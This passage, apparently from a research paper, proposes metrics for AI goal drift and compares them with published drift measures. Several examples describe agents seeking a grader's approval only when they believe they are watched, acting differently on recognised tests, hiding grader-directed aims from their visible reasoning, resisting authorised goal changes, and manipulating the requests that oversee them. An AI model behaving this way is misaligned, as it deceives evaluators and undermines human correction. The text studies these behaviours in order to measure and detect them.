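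The corridor agent that always heads for the right end does have a goal. It pursues the same thing wherever the coin is, so ω(r) is 0 for every r, although the designers wanted it to reach the coin. ω measures goal constancy. To measure agreement with the intended goal R\*, we need a second quantity for each situation:

δ(s) = d_G(G(s), R\*).

In the two-place corridor, δ(s) is 1 for this agent. The two quantities work together through the triangle inequality, according to which a direct route is never longer than a detour. If s and s′ are at most r apart, then

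δ(s′) ≤ δ(s) + ω(r).

If a test shows that δ(s) is at most 0.01 and ω(r) is 0.01, the system's goal in s′ is within a STARC distance of 0.02 of the intended one. In the two-place corridor, worst-case regret is at most 4 times that distance, so an agent that pursued its goal perfectly would lose at most 8% of the range of possible rewards.

The inequality holds only if δ and ω use the same distance between goals. Suppose an evaluator measured δ only in the training environment, where the coin is always on the right. The distance between "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" is 0 there, so the evaluator would get 0 for both terms and expect no error when the coin moves to the left. Showing that δ is small under the correct distance requires tests with the coin elsewhere or evidence from inside the network.

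An agent might seek a grader's approval when it believes someone is grading it and pursue something else otherwise. Two situations can have the same files, tools and user request, and differ only in what the agent believes. If d_S ignores beliefs, the distance between these situations is 0 even though the agent's goals differ, so ω(0) is greater than 0. This means d_S leaves out something that affects the goal. Including the agent's beliefs in the situation fixes this.

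Both kinds of behaviour may also come from a single goal. For example, a model that seeks approval only to avoid being modified could keep the same goal and change only its strategy. If we infer the goal from one situation at a time, we would find that it changed, but if we fit one goal to all situations, we might find no change. Whether we count this as a change of goal affects ω, but δ is large either way when the model believes that nobody is grading it.

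Evaluators would have to create such situations convincingly, and they can't rely on a model to mention its grader. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. The models reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so reading their reasoning would have missed some cases. This is one reason to use the contrastive-belief test, which relies on a model's actions instead. The researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, because a model might seek reward in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

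The fourth agent manages investments for profit until an authorised person tells it to minimise emissions instead. It should obey, but doing so would change its goal substantially, making ω large. Let m be the distance between the old and new intended goals. If an agent had exactly the right goal before the instruction and its ω is 0, it keeps that goal, which is now wrong, and its δ becomes m.

Menon and colleagues met this problem when they reversed their trading agents' instructions partway through a run. They counted a model as having adopted the new goal if its average drift from the *old* goal exceeded 0.8 over the last 10 quarters. In their other experiments, a score that high would have been close to total failure. They also warn that agents which resist drift may lack corrigibility, or willingness to cooperate with people who correct them.

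One solution is to write the authority into the goal, as in "pursue what the authorised person currently asks for". The agent can then switch from profit to emissions while its goal stays the same. But an agent with this goal might find it easier to influence the request than to fulfil it. Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability, which Gunter and colleagues summarise, addresses a related danger. It requires that the agent shuts down whenever someone asks, that it ensures someone asks whenever continuing has negative expected utility, and that shutting down never causes harm. The second condition excludes an agent that obeys every request but prevents people from making the important ones.

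Alternatively, ω could exempt pairs of situations that differ by an authorised instruction. Evaluators would then have to check δ against the new intended goal. Otherwise, the exemption would also cover an agent that replaced profit with a goal other than the intended one.

Neither solution works if nobody can tell whether a change was authorized. Richard and colleagues describe a military planning system that reorders its priorities. It may be responding correctly to new intelligence or misreading the commander's intent, and both can produce the same output. A log of instructions wouldn't show which happened, because no new instruction arrived in either case. The intended goal would have to specify how priorities should depend on the intelligence.

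### How published measures compare

Published measures of goal drift mostly capture either a change between situations or a distance from the assigned goal. The drift score of Arike and colleagues compares an agent's spending under pressure with a calm run, so it is close to ω for a single pair of situations. Menon and colleagues drop the calm run and use

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total,

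which is closer to δ. Suppose an agent puts 60% of its money in the right shares and 40% in the wrong ones, with or without pressure. The first measure gives 0 and the second gives 0.4.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of criteria and metrics, includes a measure called drift velocity for distinguishing harmless adaptation from dangerous drift. Drift velocity is the latest change in a system's deviation from a reference state, divided by the number of steps the change took. A system that moves from a deviation of 0 to a deviation of 1 in 100 equal steps has a velocity of only 0.01 throughout, although it ends up as far from the reference state as possible. An agent that correctly obeys a new instruction can have a velocity of 1, so velocity alone would rank this harmless change as more dangerous than the slow drift.

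*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) handles new instructions better. It defines goal persistence as keeping objectives in force "until completion, revision, or expiry", and requires goals such as giving accurate information to take precedence over pleasing the user. The definition is verbal, with no measure of distance between goals and no limit on how much a goal may change.

| Measure | Constant but wrong goal | Authorised change of goal |
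|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues' drift score | 0 | High, if the calm run used the old goal |
| Menon and colleagues' drift score | High | Low, if measured from the new goal |
| Drift velocity | 0 | High |
| ω alone | 0 | High |
| δ, with an updated intended goal | High | Low |

### Objections

A system may have no single goal to measure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we can guess an animal's drives fairly safely, but that researchers still dispute what drives language models have, if any. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats a model's values as a probability distribution that context and reasoning shape each time the model answers.

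In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that many failures don't serve any consistent goal. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into bias, which comes from making the same mistake consistently, and variance, which comes from giving inconsistent answers. The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger variance's share of their error. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample. Larger models became more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

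The best reply is to let G return a distribution over goals, and to compare distributions using the Wasserstein distance, with d_G as the distance between goals. Suppose a model pursues goal A in 70% of runs and the opposite goal B in 30% in one situation, and each goal in half of runs in another. Moving 20% of the probability from A to B turns the first distribution into the second, so the change is 0.2. If the model instead chose between A and B at random in every situation, ω would be 0, but δ would be 0.5 if A were the intended goal. The definition then works for systems with several goals. For a system whose actions mostly fit no goal, G would still return "no goal", and developers would have to limit harmful behaviour directly.

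A second objection is that the definition assumes we know the intended goal, R\*, and if designers could write that down, much of the problem of specifying goals would already be solved. But only δ needs R\*, so evaluators can study ω without it. Similarly, Hägele and colleagues could measure variance but not bias on open-ended safety questions, because bias is defined relative to a target and those questions had no uniquely correct answer.

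People may also be able to judge what an agent should do in a particular case even if they can't write a complete reward function. They could check the agent's assigned goal against those judgments and reject it if pursuing it would mean doing something they clearly don't want. This can show that δ is large, but it is harder to show that δ is small, because a wrong goal may match people's judgments in every case they thought to check.

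The third objection concerns the supremum, which covers every pair of situations, while evaluators can test only some. Observing more ordinary behaviour may not fill the gap. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the evidence rules out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if it rules out all but one. Return to their medical AI and the patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Suppose that among past patients who naturally had this blood pressure, treatment A worked for 90% and treatment B for 10%. If they made up a share p of all past patients, the formula from Bellot and colleagues rules out treatment B only if

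p · (0.9 + 1 − 0.1) > 1,

which means that p must exceed about 56%. Below that share, the AI could still have learned a model in which B is better.

One reply is to replace the supremum with a statistical claim. If an agent's goal would change in 1% of the situations it meets in deployment, 300 randomly chosen tests would have about a 5% chance of including none of those situations. This estimate holds only if the tests come from the same distribution as deployment and the agent doesn't behave differently because it recognises them as tests.

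The structure of the definition offers another reply. Suppose we can get from any situation to any other at distance r through k equal steps, each leading to another situation in the set. The total change of goal can't exceed the sum of the changes along the way, so

ω(r) ≤ k · ω(r/k).

If no step of 0.01 changes the goal by more than 0.0005, then no shift of size 1 changes it by more than 0.05. Evaluators could therefore focus on finding small steps that produce large changes. They would still need a reliable limit on how much any small step can change the goal. The method also fails where no intermediate situations exist, as between two opposite instructions.

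Developers can also reduce the set of situations the claim has to cover. Richard and colleagues recommend approving an agent for a limited role, monitoring it in use, and setting conditions under which old test results expire. Removing situations can never increase ω, so a claim that fails for an agent in general may still hold for a narrow job.
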